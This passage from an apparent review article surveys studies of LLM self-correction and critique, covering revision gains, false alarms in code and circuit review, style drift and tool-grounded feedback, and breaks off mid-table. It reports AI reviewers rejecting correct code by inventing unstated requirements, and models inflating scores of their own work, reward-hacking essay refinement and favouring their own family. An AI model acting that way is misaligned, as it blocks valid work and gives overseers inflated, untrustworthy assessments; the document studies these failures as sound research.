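The paper also questioned one of Self-Refine's successes. In *constrained generation*, the model must write text that includes a long list of given concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but their feedback prompt described the requirement more fully than the prompt for the first draft, so the critic in effect had a success criterion that the generator lacked. With a clearer first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

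Kamoi and colleagues generalized this objection in their 2024 survey. They argue that a fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give using the same information the critic and reviser will have. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for first drafts contained examples with wrong labels. After excluding weak first prompts and experiments that used correct answers, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as lists that can be split into separate claims. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, or after training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. The survey mainly covers work up to May 2024. It reported a lack of good evidence for self-correction through prompting alone, and noted that most experiments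 had used simple feedback prompts that could be improved.

### Results from 2026

Newer results are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 2.5 or 3, depending on the benchmark). They chose six benchmarks on which they thought a second look might help: SAT problems, the BBEH collection of reasoning tasks, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level exam HLE, and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and revised it, without access to tools or the correct answers.

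Revision gave a statistically significant gain on every benchmark when the five models were pooled. The clearest gains were on SAT, where Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Haiku from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems.

The gains on HLE came about differently. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if more than about 78% of first answers are wrong, and 86.5% were. On multiple-choice questions this hard, even arbitrary changes of answer would correct some wrong ones.

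The main exception was Haiku on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain target words and away from others. Haiku's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 with self-correction, and it changed its clue in about 99% of turns. When a model replaces nearly every clue, including the good ones, revision helps only if the second clue tends to be better than the first. The other four models improved on Codenames, and Stav and colleagues treat Haiku's result as specific to that model and task. Declines elsewhere were smaller. Mistral Large and Haiku each lost about a point on BBEH's multiple-choice questions, and Mistral Large's already very low score on Wordle fell further.

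Stav and colleagues compared a first answer with the result of one or two further model calls. They did not match compute, and they did not compare the result with resampling or majority voting.

An August 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. They tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Their method draws eight solutions to each problem, puts each solution through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction, and takes a majority vote over the revised answers. For two of the models, they also ran the method without the critic, so that the reviser saw only the solution. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of the problem sets.

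| Model | Problems | Vote over 8 unrevised answers | Revision, no critic | Revision with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| | OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| | AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| | OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| | AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

In each row, revision without a critic provides between about half and nine tenths of the gain. The written critique adds another 1.2 to 5 points, but some of that may come from the extra tokens, because the critic adds one model call to every round. On the two remaining sets, AIME24 and AIME25, where one question is worth 3.3 points, results were mixed across models.

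The comparison with voting matches the number of initial solutions but not total compute. Voting over eight answers takes 8 model calls, while the full method takes 104. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this and report gains per unit of extra compute, but they do not compare the two methods at an equal budget, so it is unclear whether a larger vote would have closed the gap. It may not have, because they found that extra samples mostly repeated the same few lines of reasoning.

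Another June 2026 study, *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), examined the critiques themselves. It tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. After a wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, and was asked to write a hint without revealing the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, revision could not make a correct answer wrong, yet overall accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and the longest often repeated phrases or drifted into unrelated text.

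Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. This is persuasive for models of that size, though writing a useful hint without giving away the answer is harder than pointing out an error. They compared the new attempts only with the first ones, so part of the 4.4-point gain may come from simply trying again. Their result fits the table above, in which small models gained a lot from revision but comparatively little from the written critique.

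### Why the results differ

The studies that report gains and those that report losses mostly used different tasks. Self-correction works best when the model can run a check that is easier than the task, as on SAT. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how verifiable each BBEH task was, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the model has less to check, since a second look mostly means rereading the passage. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, it lowered accuracy for 9 of 26. On preference tasks, a rewrite is less likely to turn a success into a failure because many different replies are acceptable.

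Low starting accuracy leaves more to repair, but the experimental setup can also cause it. In Zhang's study, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 17.4% of GSM8K's grade-school problems on the first attempt. Bilal and colleagues measured 46.4% for a model of the same name on MATH500, which is much harder. Some of Zhang's first answers may have been incomplete, or the scoring program may have misread them. Zhang warns that token limits and answer extraction can change the measured results. A second pass that completes or reformats an answer is useful, but the model has not found a mistake in its reasoning. When Song and colleagues trained models on the models' own filtered answers, some of the first-round improvement similarly came from following the required answer format.

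Deciding when to revise matters as much as the revision. The successful GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 runs and Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's experiment used the correct answers to make this decision, but a deployed model has to make it alone. Prompt wording gives only limited control over when a model revises. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five revision prompts, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it least. With OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, a rule that kept the first answer by default prevented the model from replacing any right answers with wrong ones, but also from correcting any wrong answers, so 533 answers were right before and after.

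Zhang also trained a classifier to decide whether a first answer was worth revising, using signals from that answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because it is unclear whether every classifier's test data was fully separate from the data used to build it.

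Newer models may also be better at reviewing their own work, but the evidence does not separate this from other explanations. Stav and colleagues used none of the benchmarks from the 2023 experiments, and they selected tasks that seemed suited to revision. Gemini Pro, their strongest model, gained only 1.4 points on BBEH's open-ended questions and 1.1 on its multiple-choice ones. They suggest that the model left fewer errors to fix and may already correct itself while reasoning, before giving its first answer. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

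In all four 2026 studies, the same model wrote, reviewed and revised the answers, although Zhang also tested the separate classifier for deciding when to revise. A separate critic would not miss exactly the same errors. Song and colleagues tested separate critics by pairing different models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The generation-verification gap grew as the verifier became more capable. It shrank as the generator became more capable, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect. A weaker verifier did not reliably produce a positive gap. But Lin and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes judged a stronger model's answers more accurately than the stronger model did.

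## How free-form critique goes wrong

Free-form critique, such as the reply to "review this code and suggest improvements", can raise false alarms, which increase the disruption rate, or miss faults, which lowers the recovery rate. It can also produce vague or trivial comments, which use up a revision without repairing anything.

### False alarms

Circuit designs are a clean test of critique because a simulator can settle whether a design works. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The two modules in a pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails. Twelve models judged one module at a time as correct or buggy, without running it. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

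The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies their error rates to a batch in which 20% of the modules are buggy.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 71% |
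| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 69% |

About seven in ten of GPT-4.1's complaints in such a batch would be about correct code, even though it looks like an excellent reviewer if one counts only the bugs it finds.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the language, for example on how many bits an intermediate result keeps. Some invented requirements on latency, reset style or coding conventions that were not in the specification. Others rejected modules for using legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. Asking the same model again did not remove these errors. Three of the models each judged every module five times, and they gave 93% to 94% of the modules the same verdict every time.

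In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the same tendency in five older models that reviewed Python programs. They took 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program and sorted them by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the algorithm was wrong or incomplete, often without naming an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not state, 13.2% on a boundary error that did not exist and 11.7% on a misreading of the task.

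GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when Jin and Chen asked only for a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to fix whatever it rejected. Its acceptance rate for buggy programs fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompt mostly made it stricter. Mistral Small, however, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain itself. Jin and Chen's earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), suggests that models reject more correct code because having to justify an answer and then patch the code leads them to assume that the code has a defect.

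In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* replicated the study with six newer models from six vendors, after first checking the labels. The released tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, defined their assertions but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, and some programs labeled correct were wrong. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The benchmark counted a reviewer's correct rejection of this program as a false alarm.

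| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejection by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7) with audited labels, compared with an average of 18.8 points in the original study. The audited set also adds Java programs. For the last row, the author searched for counterexamples to the supposedly correct programs and removed the programs that failed. The search concentrated on programs the reviewers had rejected, so the figures in that row may be slightly too low.

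Better labels explain only part of the difference between the studies, because the newer models rejected far fewer programs even under the original scoring. Models, sampling settings and system prompts all changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered. The studies agree fairly well on the relative effect of the longer prompt, which multiplied false rejections by about 1.4 to 1.6 in every row.

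The longer prompt also produced useful fixes. When the reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test suites. By the replication's estimate, asking for explanations and fixes in a batch of 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would add about 2.0 false alarms and yield 9.2 working repairs. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a reviser or a programmer uses the repairs, but not if the pipeline uses only the verdict. Even so, about a third of the rejections in that batch would be of correct programs, and a reviser that acts on them can break working code. Stronger models reject fewer correct programs. Under the longer prompt and with audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

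Asking for reasons does not have to increase false alarms if the reasons come before the verdict. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it. Mahmud tested both orders on three models that had rejected many correct modules. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on average, and adding an instruction to trace the circuit step by step raised the gain to 13 points. The same instruction did not improve accuracy when the verdict came first. In one such response, Gemma 4 judged a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. With the reason first, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Results changed little for models that already reason at length before answering.

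### Generic advice

A comment like "Improve the error handling" applies to almost any program, so a critic can write it without having found a fault. It also doesn't identify a line for the reviser to change. In Madaan and colleagues' sentiment task, generic feedback improved results much less than specific feedback did.

Mahmud measured how often a reviewer that correctly rejects a module can also say what is wrong with it. Two judge models used the correct module and the output of the failed simulation to class each explanation as naming the real defect, naming a nonexistent one, or being too vague to locate any. Over all twelve reviewers, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and the seven most accurate reviewers gave no vague ones. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%, so a reviser would often have learned that a module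 had a bug but not what it was. Vague criticism of short programs therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of less capable models, at least when the program contains a definite bug.

A specific but false explanation can be worse than a vague one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they flagged a legal SystemVerilog construct instead of the reset. A reviser that followed either critique would have rewritten the construct and left the fault in place.

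Longer documents give a critic more room for stock complaints, and peer review offers some indirect evidence about them. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, extracted the separate problems raised in reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and measured how far two reviews of the same paper repeat each other. If the reviews raise the sets of problems G_A and G_B,

overlap = |G_A ∩ G_B| / min(|G_A|, |G_B|)

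The average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The average number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper.

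This is consistent with models falling back on the same few complaints. But two careful reviewers will also overlap when both find a paper's main weakness, and Gusev did not measure whether the shared complaints were good. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%.

### Style drift

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, give an example of critique that focuses on wording instead of errors. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. Its first version reversed the meaning, saying that four healthy rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4 then criticised and revised the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it never corrected the reversed meaning. The human rating was −11 both before and after the revisions,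 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

Essays show a similar pattern. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite college application essays for five rounds. Human raters scored every version for grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail, and the writer's voice. Only the grammar and punctuation scores kept rising, while the others levelled off after one round or fell in the last few.

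More recent figures on trivial comments come from single reviews, so they show how common such comments are but not whether critics drift towards them over several rounds. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,215 comments on ICLR submissions, 62.4% written by people and the rest by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 labelled the comments, and agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It classed 45.0% as resting on a doubtful or false premise. Another 27.9%, about half of the sound comments, were too minor to threaten any of the submission's main claims. *PaperCritic* had already excluded comments that did not concern the soundness of the research, so complete reviews probably contain more remarks on presentation.

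The evidence from code partly contradicts this. In Jin and Chen's count, complaints about readability and speed made up only a small share of the reasons for wrongly rejecting a program. But they asked the model whether the program met its requirement, and in their fullest prompt they told it to ignore indentation and missing type hints. An open request for improvements invites more comments on style. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from reviewing agents, though a developer can reject a comment for being either false or trivial.

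#### Why it happens

One proposed cause is that a critic asked for criticism has to complain about something, so when it runs out of errors it complains about polish. Ryu and colleagues asked five frontier models for at most eight serious criticisms of each paper and told them to leave out minor points of presentation. Claude Opus 5 averaged 8.00 criticisms per paper, so it almost always gave the maximum, and only 29.3% of them were both sound and substantive, which looks like padding. But Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.74 criticisms, and only 24.8% of those were sound and substantive, so pressure to fill a list cannot be the whole explanation.

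Surface flaws are also easier to find, because a critic can see them without running the program or following the argument. After Ryu and colleagues trained a small critic by reinforcement learning, complaints about inconsistent notation rose from 0.3% of its comments to 9.5%. These complaints were sound 25 percentage points less often than its other comments. In one, the critic proposed correcting an equation by replacing it with an identical one. A model can evidently make such complaints without working out what the symbols mean. The example fits the explanation but does not test it, because the experiment did not vary how hard the errors were to see.

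Training may contribute to poor critiques if raters reward the ones that look thorough. McAleese and colleagues, who trained a critic on human rankings, warn that style influences which critique people prefer. But they told their raters to favour concise critiques without nitpicks, and the resulting critic made fewer nitpicks than ChatGPT. Human ratings can therefore improve or worsen critiques, depending on what raters are told to value.

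Finally, most loops do not penalise trivial points. Ryu and colleagues trained a small critic with rewards for sound comments, substantive comments, and reviews that found the serious problems already known. With these rewards, 47.4% of its comments were both sound and substantive, compared with at most 24.9% when they trained the same model by other methods. But the figure was 52.8% without the reward for substance and 13.1% without the reward for soundness, so most of the improvement in precision seems to come from penalising false comments. The reward for finding known serious problems still discouraged trivial comments indirectly, so a direct penalty might still help in other systems.

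#### A test for drift

A comment is style drift if acting on it would not change the verifier's result, and harmful if acting on it would turn a pass into a failure. When the verifier takes little time or compute, one can check this by making only the suggested change and running the verifier again. For the median function in the first section, adding a docstring changes no test results, while averaging the two middle values turns a failure into a pass.

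Test results can show whether a critic's comment matters only if the tests cover the problem it describes. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside the directory /safedir. The function checked whether the path began with that name, and the critic pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A test suite that tries only ordinary paths gives the same results before and after the repair, although the comment identifies a real security hole. An unchanged result can mean that the comment is trivial or that a test is missing. A critic can settle the question by supplying the missing test, in this case a path such as /safedir2/notes.txt.

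Style is sometimes the goal, as it may be for an editor. The human raters in Pan and colleagues' experiment saw better grammar and punctuation, and Xu and colleagues found that refinement made outputs more fluent and easier to understand. If the success criteria include style, a comment on style changes the verifier's result and passes the test. A critic goes wrong when it treats its own preferences as requirements, as the Verilog reviewers did with reset style. The test handles readability badly, because readable code helps months later, when someone has to change it, and few verifiers measure that. A team may reasonably accept some comments that the test would exclude.

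### Leniency and inflated scores

A lenient critic approves outputs that fail, but current models seldom do this when they review short programs. The six models in the replication of Jin and Chen accepted about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt. This figure may understate the problem because most of the bugs were planted. Mahmud included both planted and real bugs for 42 of the circuit designs. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had written, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs, which were made by a small mechanical change such as swapping an operator. Real bugs are probably harder to notice because they are in code that a model wrote to look right.

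Leniency is a more serious problem when a model repeatedly scores its own work. Xu and colleagues measured it in six models as the average difference between the model's score ŝ and the true score s over n outputs:

bias = (1/n) · Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

For three of the models, a person rated 50 translations from Yoruba before and after ten rounds of refinement. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on the 25-point scale, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human ratings did not measurably improve. In the example with the rats, GPT-4 first scored its translation −11, in agreement with the human rater. After two rounds of rewording, it gave the translation a perfect score of 0.

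Part of this growth may come from the rule for accepting revisions, which was to keep a new version only when the model's own score went up. Even if those scores were too high as often as too low, the loop would tend to keep versions that the model overrated. Quality did improve at first on an easier check, whether a text contained every word from a list. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that were complete rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round and then stalled, but the model's own estimates rose much faster than the real figure.

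Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the revision loop from the quality of the judge. The GPT-3.5 judge that took part in the revisions gave the essays increasingly high scores, while the human scores fell in the last round. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which was given one essay at a time without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could apparently judge the essays about as people did, but not when it had taken part in revising them. When the writer and judge had access to different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Every judge had the same rubric as the human raters, so written criteria alone did not prevent the inflated scores.

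In the same experiment, GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5, and human raters found that its essays improved in later rounds. The experiment started from only 23 essays, and the models in both studies are now far behind the frontier. Newer models still show some favouritism. When Mahmud used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge other models' explanations, each rated its own family more favourably, Claude by up to 9 points. That test had only one round of judging, so it doesn't show whether current models' scores still climb over repeated rounds.

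### Several complaints in one message

A free-form critique usually contains more than one comment. Each additional comment makes the critique more likely to identify the real fault, but also more likely to include a false comment. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with four comments has a 34% chance of containing at least one false comment, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance.

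McAleese and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2024 with a critic called CriticGPT. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors took about 50 minutes per program and could run it.

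The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and so did the number of nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues made the balance adjustable. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ selects longer critiques, which find more real problems but also invent more false ones. The researchers did not know which value of λ would be best for the people who used the critiques.

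A person who edits the critique can improve on this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems, though still more than people produced without help. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer that one rater had marked as flawless, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters who had no critique. So roughly three in four of the reported problems were unreal, minor or unconvincing to the person who checked them.

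In an automated loop, nobody deletes those comments before the reviser reads them. At the precision that Ryu and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5, a list of eight criticisms contains two or three worth acting on. A reviser that treats all eight alike will make several needless changes, and if the new version fails, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. The easy requests may also distract the reviser from the important one, so that it tidies up the median function but leaves the bug in place.

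How often this happens is uncertain. Neither CriticGPT's results, which concern human readers, nor the peer-review figures measure what a model does with a mixed list. An experiment could test this directly by giving the reviser the same correct complaint alone and among several trivial ones, then comparing how often it repairs the fault in each case.

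## Critique based on observations

A critic that can run a program, open a web page or look up a fact can base its comments on what it finds. This avoids some of the errors that models make when they review only by reading, but it allows new ones, because someone must choose what to run and interpret the result.

### From a test run to a complaint

For the median function from the first section, the process has four steps:

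1. Run the code on a chosen input, here median([1, 2, 3, 4]).
2. Record the input, the returned value of 3 and the expected value of 2.5, along with the source of the expected value, such as a line in the specification.
3. Write a complaint that refers to the record: "For lists of even length, position len // 2 holds the upper of the two middle values, so the function returns 3 instead of their mean."
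4. Give the reviser both the record and the complaint.

In the earlier notation, a tool T produces the evidence e = T(y), the critic writes c = C(x, y, e), and the reviser returns y₁ = R(x, y, e, c). The critic's complaint combines the observed result, that the function returned 3, with a cause the critic inferred from the code. A reviser that receives only c cannot compare that explanation with the run's result.

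The record must also come from the submitted version. The coding agent in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the code.

### How far to trust each source

The table lists common sources of observations, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source | A failure shows that | A pass shows that |
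|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or complete test | the output does not meet the formal specification | the output meets it |
| Partial tests | the output is wrong on one input | the output works on the inputs tried |
| Retrieval | a document contradicts the output | a document supports the output |
| Browser interaction | the page responded wrongly to some actions | the page responded correctly to those actions |
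| Tests the model wrote | the output or the test is wrong | the output matches the model's expectation |

Complete checks exist mainly for formal problems. For example, a short program can check a graph colouring by going through every edge and rejecting the colouring if any edge has the same colour at both ends. The program makes no mistakes about the formal problem, but that problem may not be the one the user wanted solved.

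Most software has only partial tests. A failed test usually points to a real fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the benchmarks Jin and Chen released, 12 of the 164 deliberately buggy programs for HumanEval and 35 of the 40 for QuixBugs passed the tests that came with them.

Retrieval returns an accurate copy of a text, but the text may be wrong, outdated or incomplete. The search tool in Gou and colleagues' CRITIC system passed on at most 400 characters of the top result, so the relevant sentence could easily be missing.

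A browser check clicks and types on a page, then tests what changed. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, compared an automatic browser evaluator with two people on 300 interactions. The evaluator agreed with one person in 88% of cases and with the other in 90%, while the two people agreed with each other in 92%. A scripted check like this is a partial test and may be more reliable than retrieval. In other systems, including one from Anthropic, a model operates the browser and can misread the page.

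Tests that the model writes for itself rank last because their expected outputs may be wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models repair programs using such tests in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. The method worked poorly on the basic problems in HumanEval and MBPP but showed promise on competition problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that misjudged the programs. High starting accuracy probably made this worse on the basic problems, since GPT-4o's first program already passed an extended set of tests on 88% of HumanEval problems.

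They also tried a method that doesn't need expected outputs. It runs the program on a test input, records the variables after each block of code, and has the model look for the point where the values go wrong. This gave promising improvements on basic and competition problems. The model still has to predict what the values should be, but a wrong prediction no longer appears in the feedback as a failed test.

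Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, screen generated tests. When a coding agent submits a patch (a set of changes to existing code), a separate generator writes a test for the requested behaviour. The system first runs the test on the old code and keeps it only if it fails because the behaviour is missing. A test that passes on the old code cannot show that the patch added anything. The screen removes many useless tests, but a test with a wrong expected value can still fail on the old code and be kept.

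### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In CRITIC's question-answering version, the model first answers by reasoning, without searching. It then writes a search query, receives the result as text directly after the query, and continues until it has written a critique and a new answer. The loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer no longer changes. For mathematics, the model writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns either an error message or the computed answer.

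Gou and colleagues repeated the experiments without the tools. For question answering, the model had to write its own evidence in place of the search results. The table shows ChatGPT's scores. The question-answering scores are averages over three sets of 500 questions, measured by F1, the overlap in words with a reference answer. The mathematics scores are percent accuracy on three sets of problems. In the last column, the system used the correct answers to revise only what was wrong.

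| Task | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Search accounts for most of the gain in question answering. The first answers were written without search, which could favour the revised ones in the comparison, but CRITIC also scored 8.2 points higher than ReAct, a method that lets the model search while it writes its first answer.

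The interpreter contributed much less. On TabMWP, which asks questions about tables, 12 of the 14 points gained remained without it. One likely reason is that the interpreter doesn't provide the expected answer, so when a program runs without error but prints the wrong number, the model has to detect the mistake by itself. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on SVAMP's word problems with or without the interpreter.

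CRITIC also made text less toxic, using a commercial toxicity classifier as its tool. The share of prompts that led ChatGPT to produce toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When the model scored its own text instead, the share rose to 22.3%. The 4.0% figure is hard to interpret because the same classifier guided the revisions and scored the results.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* examined a repair loop with complete tests. After a program fails, a feedback model reads the error message and explains the fault, and a repair model rewrites the program. Compared with an equal number of independent attempts, the benefit depended on the balance between first programs and repairs. On APPS, a collection of programming challenges, ten first programs from GPT-4 with one repair each passed 1.05 times as often as independent samples. Two first programs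 with ten repairs each passed 0.97 times as often. A more varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is close to a correct solution.

Better explanations made repair more effective. With feedback from a stronger model, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 beat independent sampling at every budget, although the budgets counted programs and so left out the stronger model's higher price. In another experiment, 16 people explained the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. Its repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with its own. On competition-level problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%.

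Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked how detailed such feedback needs to be. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscured names. For up to 15 rounds, either GPT-4 criticised its own solutions or an exact checker criticised them at one of three levels of detail. In another condition, the researchers sent the original question again until the checker accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

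| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker reports first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker reports all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

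Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of judging graph colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. A loop with a critic like that discards correct answers and then runs out of rounds.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little and that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a reliable checker. Three of the tasks support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the result of 25 fresh attempts. A plan runs in order, so the first impossible action shows GPT-4 where to start changing it. The same feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 understood that version too poorly to use it.

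### Results from 2026

Observations can also train a critic that later works without them. In WebLoop, the system from Meng and colleagues, one model writes a web page, criticises it and revises it. During training, a browser runs an average of 28 automatic checks per task and rewards the first draft and the revision according to the results. The critic never sees those results. It reads the requirements and the page's source code, predicts whether the page meets each requirement, and proposes fixes. Its initial reward is

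D = (share of unmet requirements it flags) + (share of met requirements it accepts) − 1

A critic that flags everything scores zero. After 15 training updates, the reward becomes H + 0.2·D, where H is the average rise in the browser score over three revisions that follow the critique.

The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The WebRISE score averages three measures of whether a page works as required, and the WebGen-Bench figures are percentages.

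| Training | WebRISE, first draft | WebRISE, revised | WebGen-Bench, first draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
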